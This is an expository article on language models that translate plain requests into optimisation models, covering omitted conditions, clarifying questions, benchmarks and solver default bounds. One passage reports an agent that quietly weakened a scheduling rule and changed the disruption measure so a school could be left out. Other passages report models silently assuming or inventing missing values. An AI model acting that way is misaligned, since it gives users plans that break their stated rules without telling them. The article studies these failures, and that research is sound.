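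The study tested one question on one model, with 20 trials per prompt, and the benefit proved fragile. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The four steps alone worked in all 100 trials of a verification run. Inside the 60-line prompt of a commercial interview-coaching product, they worked in 0% or 30% of trials, depending on the user profile. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it reasons. In one response, the model first recommended walking and then correctly explained why the car had to be there. But with the profile that scored 0%, none of the 20 responses identified the condition, so answering before reasoning may be only part of the cause.

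Wu, Xue and colleagues tested three prompts on two models, and the share of impossible tasks that the models identified and refused rose by 18 to 31 percentage points. The best prompt told the model to check first whether the tools and materials could do the job. Since every task in this benchmark is impossible, a prompt that made a model reject every task would also score well. Jo's experiments have the same limitation, because they include no errand for which walking is right.

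Li, Zhang and colleagues tested prompts on both halves of their 100 pairs. The three main prompts asked four models to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations gave a statistically reliable improvement in selectivity, a gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1 when it was asked to break down the goal. Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 less selective. Without the prompt, it missed about 8% of the conditions that applied, and nearly all the missed ones were presence conditions. The prompt reduced that share by less than half a percentage point, but GPT-5.4 also made the cautious choice about 5 percentage points more often when the condition was absent.

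A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy hardly changed on questions where the condition applied, but its rate of cautious choices rose by 31 points on questions where the condition didn't apply. An evaluation that included only the first kind of question would not have detected this harm.

On the 500-prompt test, the same list-the-conditions prompt had raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. The two tests differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring, and Li, Zhang and colleagues don't attribute the different results to any one of these.

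Li, Krishnan and Padman reported far greater harm from similar prompts, with accuracy falling by roughly 40 percentage points when the condition was absent. Some of that reported harm may come from grading errors, because they relied on a single language model to grade the answers. In a separate check, Li, Zhang and colleagues gave a grading model a note about the hidden condition, and it then marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in scenarios where the condition was absent.

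Letting a model reason at length before answering doesn't reliably help either. Tang found that this extended thinking raised scores by only about three percentage points overall and lowered them in some categories. Stating the condition in the question worked better, though someone has to think of the condition first. With one added clause, such as that the couch is too heavy to carry, all ten models in the paired test chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

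### From everyday questions to formal models

These studies all use everyday questions, mostly with a choice between two actions. The models in them didn't have to write variables and constraints, so the percentages don't predict how often a model will leave out a condition when it translates a request into formal constraints.

Omissions could be rarer in formalisation because every decision variable needs a declaration, which gives the language model a place to state the variable's domain. Textbook formulations also routinely state non-negativity, so habit should lead the model to include it, whereas in the car-wash question habit leads it to omit the needed condition. The same habit could produce unwanted constraints, such as the needless whole-number requirements that Zhang and colleagues found. Habit helps less with conditions specific to one problem. One such condition, that a warehouse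 can ship only goods it holds, resembles a presence condition. Omitted flow-balance constraints may be similar, but no study has tested the comparison.

Planning tasks come closer to formalisation, because each action has explicit preconditions. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 on such tasks and traced some of their errors to the qualification problem. The models ignored some preconditions and invented others, the same two errors seen with everyday questions. Wu and Liu's system describes the preconditions in plain language and has the model check them before each action. With GPT-4o, accuracy in judging whether an action was possible rose from 69% to 95% in one planning domain but fell from 98% to 92% in another. The system also changes other steps, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the check, and the models tested are older ones.

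To test a translator in the same way as with the couch and the lamp, we could use two requests that are identical except that one is about desks and the other is about paint. A prompt that tells the model to list every physical condition might restore the missing whole-number condition for desks but also wrongly add it for paint. If we tested only desks, that prompt would look like an improvement.

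## When to ask the user and when to assume

A translator that doesn't know whether a product comes in whole units can ask the user, choose a reading and report it, or choose one silently. It can't ask about everything, because the list of unstated conditions never ends, as McCarthy's examples of the bridge and the sea monster show, and a manager who has to confirm that the number of desks can't be negative may soon stop answering. The translator therefore needs a way to tell which gaps only the user can fill.

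Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, supply one by defining when a request is complete. Let $P$ be everything the user has stated so far, and let $\mathcal{B}(P)$ be the set of plausible ways to fill in the rest. Each completion $c$ leads to a formal structure $\phi(P, c)$, which consists of the variables, the constraints and the objective. The request is complete if

$$|\{\phi(P, c) : c \in \mathcal{B}(P)\}| = 1,$$

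which means that every plausible completion leads to the same structure. If plausible completions lead to two or more structures, the request is incomplete.

A request can be complete in this sense even if the user leaves a lot out. The workshop manager never says that the number of desks can't be negative, but no plausible completion of the request allows a negative number, so every version of the model includes $d \geq 0$.

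The definition can be applied to one condition at a time. If all reasonable readings agree on a condition, the translator should write it into the model and report it to the user. If they differ, it should ask. The definition doesn't require the report, but the translator may be wrong about which readings are reasonable, and reporting the condition lets the user object. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same test for errors and omissions in a description, classing them as recoverable if all the candidate readings imply the same correction.

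| Left unstated | Reasonable readings | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can the number of desks be negative? | No | Write the condition and report it |
| Must the number of desks be whole? | Yes for a single order, no for an average weekly rate | Ask, unless the request shows which it is |
| Must the courier return to the depot? | Yes or no | Ask |
| May demand go unmet? | No; yes, at a penalty; or yes, with late delivery | Ask |
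| What does an hour of overtime cost? | Any plausible wage | Look it up or ask |

The word "plausible" is the weak point, because nobody can list every plausible completion and the translator has to come up with them. If a language model doesn't generate the possibility of a one-way route, it will treat the courier's request as complete. The lapse that makes a model omit a condition can therefore also keep it from asking about that condition.

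The definition also compares structures, so "exactly two operating theatres" and "at most two" count as different even when both lead to the same plan. For a one-off decision, a translator could solve both versions and skip the question if the plans match. If the user will run the model every week with new figures, asking is safer because the plans may stop matching.

### Open or closed, hard or soft

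Ge and colleagues use whether a courier must return to the depot as an example of a condition that a language model may fill in without asking. In an invented case, a courier leaves a depot with two parcels, one for an address 2 km east and the other for an address 5 km west. If the courier has to come back (a closed route), both orders take 14 km. If the courier can go home from the last address (an open route), going east first takes 2 + 2 + 5 = 9 km and going west first takes 12 km.

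Suppose the translator assumes a closed route when it is really open. Both orders then look equally good, and the solver may return the longer one, which is 12 km. With the opposite mistake, the solver reports 9 km for a round that is really 14 km, and neither mistake produces an error message.

Whether demand may go unmet is a question about strictness. A hard constraint must hold in every solution, while a solution may break a soft constraint at a price. If customers want 100 units and $x$ is the number produced, the hard version is $x \geq 100$. The soft version needs a new variable $u$ for the unmet units and a penalty $p$ for each of them:

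$$x + u \geq 100, \quad u \geq 0, \quad \text{with } p\,u \text{ added to the cost.}$$

If the factory can make only 80 units, the hard version has no solution, but the soft version still returns a plan. The two versions can also give different plans when there is plenty of capacity. If a unit costs 6 to make and the penalty for not making it is 4, the soft version's plan is to make nothing. Allowing late delivery would give a third version, in which unmet demand carries over from one week to the next.

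Users often can't decide in advance how strict a condition should be. *U-Define* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, notes that they struggle to express this because strictness often depends on changing circumstances and preferences.

A language model may also soften a hard rule without being asked. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026), a language-model agent planned school start times under the rule that each school gets exactly one. The agent was asked to move one school, Everett, to 9:30 and reduce disruption. It changed the rule for a different school to "at most one" and changed the measure of disruption to ignore that school if it had no start time. The solver could then improve the score by leaving that school out of the timetable. Another version of the agent could change the optimization model only through ready-made tools, so it could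 not make this edit.

### Whether models ask

Ge and colleagues built a benchmark called OR-Clarify to test whether language models ask about such gaps. They started from complete descriptions of optimisation tasks and split each one into single facts. The business setting and the numbers stayed visible. Facts about the objective, the constraints and the assumptions could be hidden if they passed a screening step, and a fixed random procedure hid about half of those that did. The benchmark has 100 cases with one to five hidden facts each, 178 in total.

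Each hidden fact has a severity level:

| Level | Meaning | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Can change the problem itself | Is the route open or closed? | 75 |
| P1 | Can leave the model incomplete or materially wrong | Does unmet demand carry a penalty? | 83 |
| P2 | A secondary boundary or matter of interpretation | May vehicles be scheduled across midnight? | 20 |

The tested model reads the incomplete description and then either asks a question or declares that it is ready to write the formal model. A second language model, which has the hidden facts, plays the user and answers only the current question. A third model then judges the conversation against the list of hidden facts. The tested model gets credit for a fact only if it asked about that fact, or explicitly checked an assumption about it, before declaring itself ready, and it gets no credit for vague catch-all questions.

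The judge also counts silent assumptions, where the tested model never confirmed a hidden fact but later treats a particular value as established, for example by stating that every route returns to the depot. Listing the point as unresolved doesn't count. This standard is strict because an assumption counts as silent even if it appears in the model's closing summary, where the user could read it and object.

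Ge and colleagues tested four models, with five runs per case and up to 20 turns per run. Their main measure, the share of runs in which a model recovered every P0 and P1 fact, ranged from 43.4% for GLM-5.1 with multiple-choice questions to 58.3% for Opus 4.8 with either free-form or multiple-choice questions. The models made between 0.42 and 0.71 silent assumptions per run, although the average case has only 1.78 hidden facts. They asked only two to four questions per run, so the 20-turn limit can't explain why they missed so much.

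Studies of other tasks suggest the same. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises two tests. In one, ten models asked too few questions, and this got worse as conversations went on. In the other, agents that use software tools tended to invent missing values instead of asking for them.

OR-Clarify's percentages don't show how often a model would miss something in a real request. People leave out what seems obvious to them, whereas the benchmark hides facts at random.

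The screening step also limits the results. Before hiding any facts, Ge and colleagues set aside those whose mathematical meaning is already clear from the visible text. In their example, 15,000 available production hours imply an upper limit, so there is nothing to ask. But a demand of 1,000 units leaves open whether the factory must meet it exactly or may deliver late.

Likewise, the screening would rarely keep non-negativity, since the word "desks" already implies it. OR-Clarify therefore tests the part of the working rule about asking. A model could recover every hidden fact in the benchmark and still omit $d \geq 0$. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark for large optimisation problems, makes a similar division. Its descriptions deliberately omit non-negativity and the requirement that yes-or-no decisions take whole-number values when a reader can infer them from the business context, so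 the tested model has to supply these conditions itself.

### Keeping a record of gaps

InterOPT, a method by Ge and colleagues, separates finding the gaps from choosing what to ask. Each turn has four steps:

1. The language model reads the description, the conversation and its own record of gaps. It searches six areas: objectives, the scope of the decision, operating constraints, time boundaries, relationships between things, and hard or soft rules. It can add up to three gaps to the record, each with supporting evidence from the text.
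2. The model decides whether to ask or to declare itself ready. If it decides to ask, it drafts three questions, each tied to an open gap if there is one.
3. A selector, which is another call to the same model, picks one question. It favours questions that could change the objective, then those about business rules, then the scope of the decision, and then the risk of a silent assumption.
4. The user answers. The program marks the gap as "asked" rather than "resolved", because an answer may not settle it.

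The record of gaps doesn't control when the conversation stops, so the model can signal that it is ready while gaps are still open. An empty record also doesn't prove that the request is complete, because the search may have missed a gap.

Ge and colleagues compared InterOPT with simpler methods, using DeepSeek V4 Pro for all of them. One of these methods was the interview stage of *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026), a system for business users. Its interviewer asks at most one question per turn and finishes with a summary of the objective, variables and constraints for the user to correct.

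| | All P0 and P1 facts recovered | Questions per run | Silent assumptions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form questions, no added method | 47.2% | 3.2 | 0.68 |
| Free-form questions, InterOPT | 53.8% | 4.8 | 0.56 |
| Free-form questions, *ORPilot* interview | 58.3% | 4.9 | 0.27 |
| Multiple choice, no added method | 50.6% | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| Multiple choice, InterOPT | 67.5% | 10.0 | 0.37 |

With multiple choice, InterOPT gained 17 percentage points but asked over four times as many questions. The extra questions helped, since InterOPT kept recovering facts after the simpler methods had levelled off. With free-form questions, InterOPT had no lead. The *ORPilot* interview recovered more facts with about the same number of questions and left half as many silent assumptions. It also brought DeepSeek V4 Pro to the level Opus 4.8 reached without any added method.

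InterOPT's main failure with free-form questions was stopping too early, which the judge found in 203 of 500 runs (40.6%). When Ge and colleagues removed the second stage, so that the gap search supplied the questions and determined when to stop, questions doubled to 9.5 per run and silent assumptions fell to 0.25. But the share of runs that recovered all the important facts fell slightly, to 50.6%, so a model can ask more questions and still miss important facts.

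In the multiple-choice setting, removing the gap search lowered recovery from 67.5% to 56.4%, while removing only the second stage lowered it to 61.5%.

Multiple-choice questions risk offering no option that fits. The multiple-choice methods in the table let the user write a correction instead. In a version without written corrections, the simulated user had to pick the closest answer, and recovery was 44.7% instead of 50.6%. The model also asked different questions in the two versions, so the lack of written corrections may not account for the whole difference.

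### Missing numbers

The completeness definition doesn't cover a missing number well. Every plausible overtime wage leads to the same variables and constraints, but the solver can't calculate a cost without the wage. OR-Clarify avoids the issue by leaving all numbers visible.

Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026), in *SAILOR*, study this other kind of gap. In one of their examples, a food factory has 50 skilled workers, who earn 360 yuan a week, or 540 with overtime. The researchers hide every number except a penalty of 0.5 yuan per kilogram for delivering one of the foods late. A language model that translates this description into code has to put something in place of each missing figure, and the code runs no matter what the model chooses.

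SAILOR lists every number in the generated code and compares it with the numbers in the description. Any number that doesn't appear in the description counts as a guess. For each guess, the program starts with a range from a hundredth of the guessed value to a hundred times that value. It then varies the number within the range and solves the model again to see how far the result moves. This gives an importance score $s$ between 0 and 1. The program ranks each possible question by

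$$\text{score} = \Delta H \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}s\right),$$

where $\Delta H$ is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the number. After each answer, it replaces the guess in the code, solves the model again and updates the scores.

The simple comparison with the text doesn't recognise "forty" as 40, and it could miss a wrong guess if the same number appears elsewhere in the description. SAILOR also can't detect a missing constraint, because the code has no number for it to check.

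Sadeghi and colleagues hid important numbers in each of 1,723 problems from seven existing collections, then tested SAILOR on them. The table gives the share of problems for which the final objective value matched the benchmark's answer.

| Collection | Without questions | With questions | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4LP | 16.3% | 87.6% | 1.4 |
| EasyLP | 34.2% | 79.8% | 1.5 |
| NL4OPT | 13.2% | 78.1% | 1.4 |
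| ReSocratic | 13.1% | 77.9% | 1.8 |
| IndustryOR | 15.0% | 64.3% | 2.4 |
| ComplexOR | 5.6% | 50.0% | 1.9 |
| ComplexLP | 5.7% | 27.0% | 5.7 |

The gains are large, but they may come partly from an extra step in which the language model revises its remaining guesses after each answer. The simulated user also gave the exact figure every time, even when the question was, for example, whether the wage was above or below 400. A real manager might give a rough figure, use the wrong unit or not know.

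Asking in order of importance made no clear difference. The average across the seven collections was 66.4% with the importance scores and 66.1% without them, so Sadeghi and colleagues switched the scores off in the version they released. The test should have favoured the scores, because the researchers had chosen which numbers to hide by much the same measures of importance. A likely reason is that SAILOR could ask up to 30 questions and usually needed one or two. If the program eventually asks about nearly every missing number, the order hardly matters. It could matter a great deal with a user who gives up after three questions, but the study didn't test that.

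The quality of the first translation mattered far more. If that translation omits the limit on overtime, the optimization model is still wrong even with the correct overtime wage. When Sadeghi and colleagues replaced GPT-5.3-Codex with the older GPT-4o mini, the match rate on NL4LP fell from 87.6% to 44.4%.

### What a question costs

A simple calculation shows when a question is worth asking. Let $q$ be the probability that the translator's preferred reading is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, and $c$ the cost of a question that would settle the matter. The expected loss from assuming is $qL$, so the translator should ask when

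$$qL > c.$$

If a wrong route costs 200 and the manager's time for one question is worth 5, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error, $q$, is above 2.5%. When the model assumes that the number of desks can't be negative, $q$ is practically zero, so the question isn't worth asking even if an error would cause a large loss. When it assumes whether the courier has to return, $q$ could easily be a third.

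*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weighs how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a simulated household where an agent had to cook to a user's taste, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Giving a model more time to reason didn't have this effect, and in the question-answering tests, models at higher reasoning settings asked very little.

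All the users discussed so far were simulated, so they couldn't get tired of questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), 76 people described pictures so that an image generator could reproduce them. An assistant asked up to 15 questions per picture, but people could stop whenever they liked, and they answered a median of three. InterOPT's ten questions seem like a lot by comparison, although a manager planning a month's production has more reason to be patient than someone describing a picture.

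The same study shows that better questions can reduce the burden. The researchers trained one version of the assistant to recover as much hidden detail as possible from simulated users. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with this version, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and the pictures were closer to the original. The trained version's questions and people's answers were longer, but the rounds took less time overall. In a trip-planning study with real users, *LAPPI* (2025) found that non-experts could specify an optimisation problem through conversation, and that the resulting routes met time limits better than a baseline system's.

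An agent can sometimes find the answer without asking the user. Last month's routes, for example, may show whether the courier returns to the depot. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse the choice between searching records and asking a busy person, with separate penalties for interrupting, answering, waiting and searching. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they do, and each search finds an existing answer half the time. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance, so at some point asking becomes the better choice. Wang and colleagues also find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits.

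She and colleagues tested how well a language model can decide when to ask the user. They wrote 414 descriptions with deliberate errors and omissions, 323 of which lacked the information to correct them. The language model sent 320 descriptions to the user, including 88.5% of those that needed an answer and 34 that didn't. Compared with always asking, it avoided 94 conversations, 37 of which were necessary. If each of those 37 led to a wrong model, avoiding the conversations lowers the total cost only when a conversation costs more than 37/94, or about 39%, of what a wrong model costs. With the costs of 5 and 200 used above, always asking would cost less.

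Even so, asking selectively raised the share of correct solutions from 47.1% to 73.2%. Perfect decisions about when to ask would have raised it to 76.8%. She and her colleagues calculated these figures by combining separately recorded steps, again with a simulated user.

The calculation changes if the user can correct a wrong assumption afterwards. Let $r$ be the probability that the user notices the mistake in time, and $k$ the cost of correcting it. The expected loss from assuming is then

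$$q\,(rk + (1 - r)L).$$

With $q = 0.1$, $k = 10$, and the earlier values of 200 for the loss and 5 for the question, the expected loss from assuming is 2.9 if the user notices nine mistakes in ten, so assuming is better than asking. If the user notices only half, the expected loss is 10.5, and asking is better. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR asked less when the simulated user could easily correct its answers. But that user could compare each answer with a known intention, whereas a manager may not recognise a wrong constraint. Reporting an assumption helps because it raises $r$, which is close to zero for a silent assumption unless the plan itself looks odd.

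Asking questions may lower $r$ for everything else. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an assistant. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person then received one correct recommendation and two that broke a requirement stated in the task. Those who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, while the others spent 81, and they accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39%. They also accepted more of the correct ones, so the questions made people more accepting in general.

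The effect was strongest when the fault was closely related to what the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant might ask who should install the lock, then recommend an option that respects the answer but misses the one-week deadline for installation. People accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of fault, compared with 43% when the fault was in a part of the decision that no question had covered. None of these people were checking a formal model, but the same could happen with one. A manager who has just told the translator that the courier returns to the depot may be less likely to notice that the model has the wrong delivery times for that route.

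## Writing the unstated conditions into the model

Where no question to the user is needed, the translator has to write the condition into the model itself. Its first draft will probably omit fewer such conditions if it works in a fixed order:

1. Name every quantity that the solver may choose, with its meaning, unit and domain.
2. Go through an inventory of common conditions and note whether each kind applies to this request, and why.
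3. Write the formulas and then the code, with every bound and type spelled out.
4. Tell the user in ordinary words which conditions it has added.

Step 2 includes the reason as a precaution because, as the couch and lamp questions showed, a model that only lists necessary conditions may apply some that are absent.

### An inventory of unstated conditions

The inventory below draws on two catalogues of the mistakes language models make in formalisation, one by Zhang and colleagues and the other in *AlphaOPT* (Kong, Qu and colleagues, 2025).

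| Kind | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | $x \geq 0$ | Nobody can make −15 desks |
| Whole numbers | $x \in \{0, 1, 2, \dots\}$ | A golf course can't send out 17.14 carts |
| Yes/no choice | $y \in \{0, 1\}$ | A warehouse is open or closed, never 40% open |
| Balance | $I_{t-1} + x_t = d_t + I_t$ | Last week's stock plus this week's production equals this week's sales plus the stock left over |
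| Link between variables | $x \leq Cy$ | A warehouse with capacity $C$ ships goods only if it is open |
| One place at a time | $\sum_w z_{wt} \leq 1$ | A nurse works on at most one ward $w$ in shift $t$ |
| Order in time | $S_b \geq S_a + p_a$ | Painting starts only after sanding, which takes $p_a$ hours, has finished |
| Consistent units | $\tfrac{30}{60}x \leq 40$ | Desks that take 30 minutes each must fit into 40 hours |

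The list isn't complete. Its simple formulas also need adjusting to the problem, and models often get the adjustment wrong.

Balance is a good example. In a problem that Zhang and colleagues describe, seven warehouses hold 1,793 units in total and need 1,494, and each can send goods to any other. A language model required every warehouse to end with exactly the stock it needs:

$$\text{initial}_i + \text{inflow}_i - \text{outflow}_i = \text{required}_i.$$

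If we add the seven equations, the shipments cancel, because whatever leaves one warehouse enters another. This gives 1,793 = 1,494, so no solution exists. The equations don't allow warehouses to keep the 299 surplus units, and replacing $=$ with $\geq$ fixes this.

Late delivery changes the balance again. If $B_t$ is the number of units that customers are still waiting for at the end of week $t$, the correct equation is

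$$I_{t-1} + x_t + B_t = I_t + d_t + B_{t-1}.$$

With 10 units in stock, 30 produced and 50 ordered, 10 units have to be delivered late, and both sides of the balance equation equal 50. Language models often give the backorder term $B_t$ the wrong sign. The term belongs in the formal model only if the request allows late delivery.

Two jobs that share a machine need a rule that one finishes before the other starts, but the request may not fix which goes first. The usual formulation has one yes/no variable $y$, which is 1 if job $a$ goes first, and a large constant $M$:

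$$S_b \geq S_a + p_a - M(1 - y), \qquad S_a \geq S_b + p_b - My.$$

When $y = 1$, the first inequality makes $b$ wait for $a$, and $M$ is meant to switch the second one off. If $M$ is too small, the second inequality adds an unwanted constraint. With $M = 5$ and $p_b = 2$, for example, job $b$ would have to start within three hours of job $a$. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting $M$ to 100 plus the total processing time of all jobs.

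A delivery route has to form a single trip. If the model requires only that the driver enters and leaves every city once, the solver can return several separate loops. A standard remedy gives each city $i$ a position $u_i$ in the route and adds, for $n$ cities,

$$u_i - u_j + n\,x_{ij} \leq n - 1,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the driver goes directly from $i$ to $j$. In that case the inequality becomes $u_j \geq u_i + 1$, so each city comes later than the one before it. A loop can't satisfy this, because its last city leads back to its first. The constraint must therefore leave out the starting city, since the driver does have to return there. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B often included the starting city, which left the problem without a solution.

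### Default bounds

If the code gives no bounds for a variable, the tool applies its defaults. In gurobipy, the Python interface to Gurobi, a new variable has a lower bound of zero, no upper bound and a continuous domain. The linprog function in SciPy, a Python library, and the open-source solver lp_solve also set a lower bound of zero. Variables in the modelling language GNU MathProg have no lower bound unless the code gives one, according to the manual on manpagez. PuLP, Pyomo, CVXPY, AMPL, JuMP and MATLAB's linprog also generally leave variables free, meaning they can take any value, positive or negative.

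The workshop from the earlier example shows the difference. Here is its model in gurobipy, with 150 labour hours and no mention of signs:

```python
d = m.addVar()
s = m.addVar()
m.addConstr(d + s <= 40)
m.addConstr(d + 3*s <= 150)
m.setObjective(20*d + 40*s, GRB.MAXIMIZE)
```

And here is the same model in MathProg:

```
var d;
var s;
s.t. machine: d + s <= 40;
s.t. labour: d + 3*s <= 150;
maximize profit: 20*d + 40*s;
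```

The gurobipy version returns 40 shelves and a profit of 1,600. The MathProg version returns −15 desks, 55 shelves and a profit of 1,900. The translator made the same omission in both, but it did harm only in the MathProg version because the default bounds differ.

Programmers can therefore introduce the error by moving a correct program to another tool. Zhang and colleagues print a reference program that plans the production, sales and stock of three products over five periods and sets no bounds on any of these variables. The program is correct in gurobipy, but a line-by-line translation into MathProg would allow negative stock. The objective subtracts 15 dollars for each unit stored, so each unit of negative stock would add 15 dollars to the profit.

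Variables are continuous by default in gurobipy, SciPy and MathProg, so with 101 labour hours the workshop gets 9.5 desks and 30.5 shelves in all three unless the code declares them as integers. As a partial exception, gurobipy forces a variable to be yes/no if the code uses it as the switch in an indicator constraint, such as a rule that a closed warehouse ships nothing.

### When a default of zero is wrong

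Some quantities can properly be negative. Suppose a firm has 10,000 euros in the bank and an interest-free overdraft of up to 40,000. It has to pay a 30,000 bill in January, and a customer will pay a 50,000 invoice in February. The customer also offers to pay any part of the invoice in January, at a 20% discount. The best plan is to refuse the offer and let the account fall to −20,000 for a month.

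If the gurobipy code doesn't give the cash position a lower bound, gurobipy sets the bound to zero by default. The firm then has to raise 20,000 in January, so the solver's plan collects 25,000 of the invoice early and gives up 5,000 unnecessarily. The solver reports the plan as "optimal", and no number in it looks strange. Without the customer's offer, the solver would report that the problem is infeasible, and somebody would at least look for the cause.

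Both forms occur in practice. In the forum thread *Does gurobi automatically assume positive variable values?* (2012), a user got an optimal solution with one variable at 4 and two at exactly zero, and suspected a hidden condition. Christopher Maes confirmed that a variable's lower bound defaults to zero and showed how to change it.

An unstated condition can also be confusing when it makes the model infeasible. Gurobi can extract a small set of contradictory conditions in which removing any one resolves the conflict. In Gurobi's *computeIIS and default lower bound of 0*, a user had required a variable to be at most −1, and the file with the conflict listed that requirement but not the default lower bound of zero that it contradicted. The user called this "super misleading", and Gurobi replied that the file follows the usual conventions.

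Those conventions belong to the LP format, a common text format for optimisation models. IBM's *Bounds in LP file format* also gives zero as the default lower bound. An exported file therefore lists bounds for a variable that may go negative but not for one with the usual bounds. A user in Gurobi's *The bounds of the variables* found one variable marked "free" but no bound listed for another that had to be non-negative. A reader can review the export by searching for "free" and checking whether each variable marked that way should be able to go below zero.

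### Declaring domains and reporting assumptions

The simplest protection is to write the bounds and type of every variable, even where they match the defaults:

```python
desks = m.addVar(lb=0, vtype=GRB.INTEGER, name="desks_per_week")
cash = m.addVar(lb=-40000, vtype=GRB.CONTINUOUS, name="net_cash_eur")
```

The declarations keep their meaning when somebody moves the program to another tool, and the names record the units. A reviewer can also see that the author chose zero as the limit for desks and −40,000 as the limit for cash. The solver ignores the names, so a unit in a name helps only if a person or a program compares it with the formulas.

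Upper bounds need more care. The workshop can't make more than 40 desks with 40 machine hours, so a translator might add `ub=40`. That changes nothing today, but if the workshop buys another machine and the hours rise to 60, the bound would still limit it to 40 desks. Kong and colleagues found that advising a model to give variables explicit bounds sometimes led it to invent upper limits, which made its solutions worse.

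A manager won't read declarations, so the translator should also return a list of its assumptions in ordinary words. For the workshop it might be:

- The number of desks and shelves can't be negative.
- The workshop can't sell half a desk or half a shelf.
- All times are in hours.
- Customers will buy everything the workshop makes.

The last item is an assumption of the workshop model, which has no limit on sales. If customers buy only 25 shelves a week, the plan to make 40 is wrong. The manager is far more likely to notice this if the assumption is written out in a sentence than if the formula for a sales limit is simply missing.

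Gurobi's *A deeper look*, a guide to using chatbots for optimisation, recommends a similar routine. The chatbot first writes the problem as mathematics, then builds and solves the model, and finally displays the results with a note of anything it left unaddressed. The guide warns that users may think some concepts are too obvious to define, and that a language model can interpret them in surprising ways. Writing the mathematics first gives the user a chance to spot such misunderstandings. It may also improve the code, because the chatbot can refer to the formulas as it writes. Gurobi bases this advice on experience and reports no measurements.

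### Instructions in the prompt

Gurobi's template includes one instruction about variable domains: "Model non-divisible items as integer variables." The language model still has to determine which items are divisible, so following this instruction can produce an integer variable for the number of desks and a continuous one for litres of paint.

A small change in wording can make such an instruction cause errors. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 write modelling advice, and one example is to avoid adding whole-number conditions "unless explicitly required". This would prevent the needless conditions that the researchers had seen, but it would also remove the unstated whole-number condition from the golf course request. Kong and colleagues' library has a better criterion, which is whether a quantity is an indivisible count or a divisible amount, such as a flow.

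General reminders can still help somewhat. Kong and colleagues tested an earlier method, ExpeL, which collects advice from past attempts. On optimisation problems it produced 13 reminders, such as to check that each variable has the correct type and that bounds are realistic. GPT-4o solved 57.7% of the test problems with a standard prompt and 69.9% with ExpeL, but ExpeL also draws on records of similar problems, so the reminders may not account for all of the improvement. With Kong and colleagues' more specific advice, the same model solved 80.1%.

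### Hints for each type of problem

OptiMind, a system by Zhang and colleagues, gives a model advice on the type of problem it is solving. The researchers sorted training problems into 53 types, such as routing, scheduling and production planning. For each type, optimisation experts examined 10 to 20 cases in which GPT-OSS-20B's result differed from the reference answer. When the model was wrong, an expert briefly described the mistake and wrote a rule for avoiding it, leaving out the numbers specific to that problem.

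The researchers also had GPT-5 write hints. GPT-5 solved each training problem eight times, and they kept the problems on which at least six of its answers agreed and GPT-OSS-20B gave a different answer. GPT-5 then explained each mistake, merged duplicate hints and rewrote the ones that were too narrow. A hint stayed in the automatic collection only if it improved accuracy on separate problems by more than 4%.

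The model first identifies the type of each new request. The program then adds the hints for that type to the prompt, and the model must apply only those that fit the request. This resembles step 2 of the procedure above, but with a shorter inventory for each type.

The table shows the share of correct first drafts without hints and with the experts' hints. A draft counts as correct if its objective value matches the reference answer. The experts had corrected the three sets of test problems beforehand.

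| Model | IndustryOR | Mamo-Complex | OptMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.6% → 48.1% | 41.9% → 59.5% | 44.7% → 59.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.2% → 68.3% | 65.0% → 75.9% | 66.7% → 73.3% |
| GPT-5 | 82.7% → 83.6% | 87.9% → 92.6% | 81.8% → 81.4% |

The weakest model gained the most, and GPT-5 gained little except on Mamo-Complex. Models released since GPT-5 may gain even less. The scores cover errors of every kind, so they don't show how many of the corrected drafts had left out an unstated condition.

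In a separate comparison on Mamo-Complex, hints helped most when they were matched to the problem type. Accuracy was 70.0% without hints, 72.6% with hints for a randomly chosen type, 78.6% with all the hints at once and 83.8% with hints for the type that the model had identified. The type was easy to identify for these problems, since the model agreed with the experts on 200 of 210.

The automatic hints were riskier, lowering GPT-5's first-draft accuracy on IndustryOR from 82.7% to 65.7%. Zhang and colleagues had tuned them for a weaker model, and a rule against a mistake GPT-5 doesn't make may only distract it or add a condition that doesn't belong. The original version of one hint for diet problems recommended adding a binding requirement so that the cheapest diet would not be to eat nothing. The revised version warns against this when zero is a valid answer.

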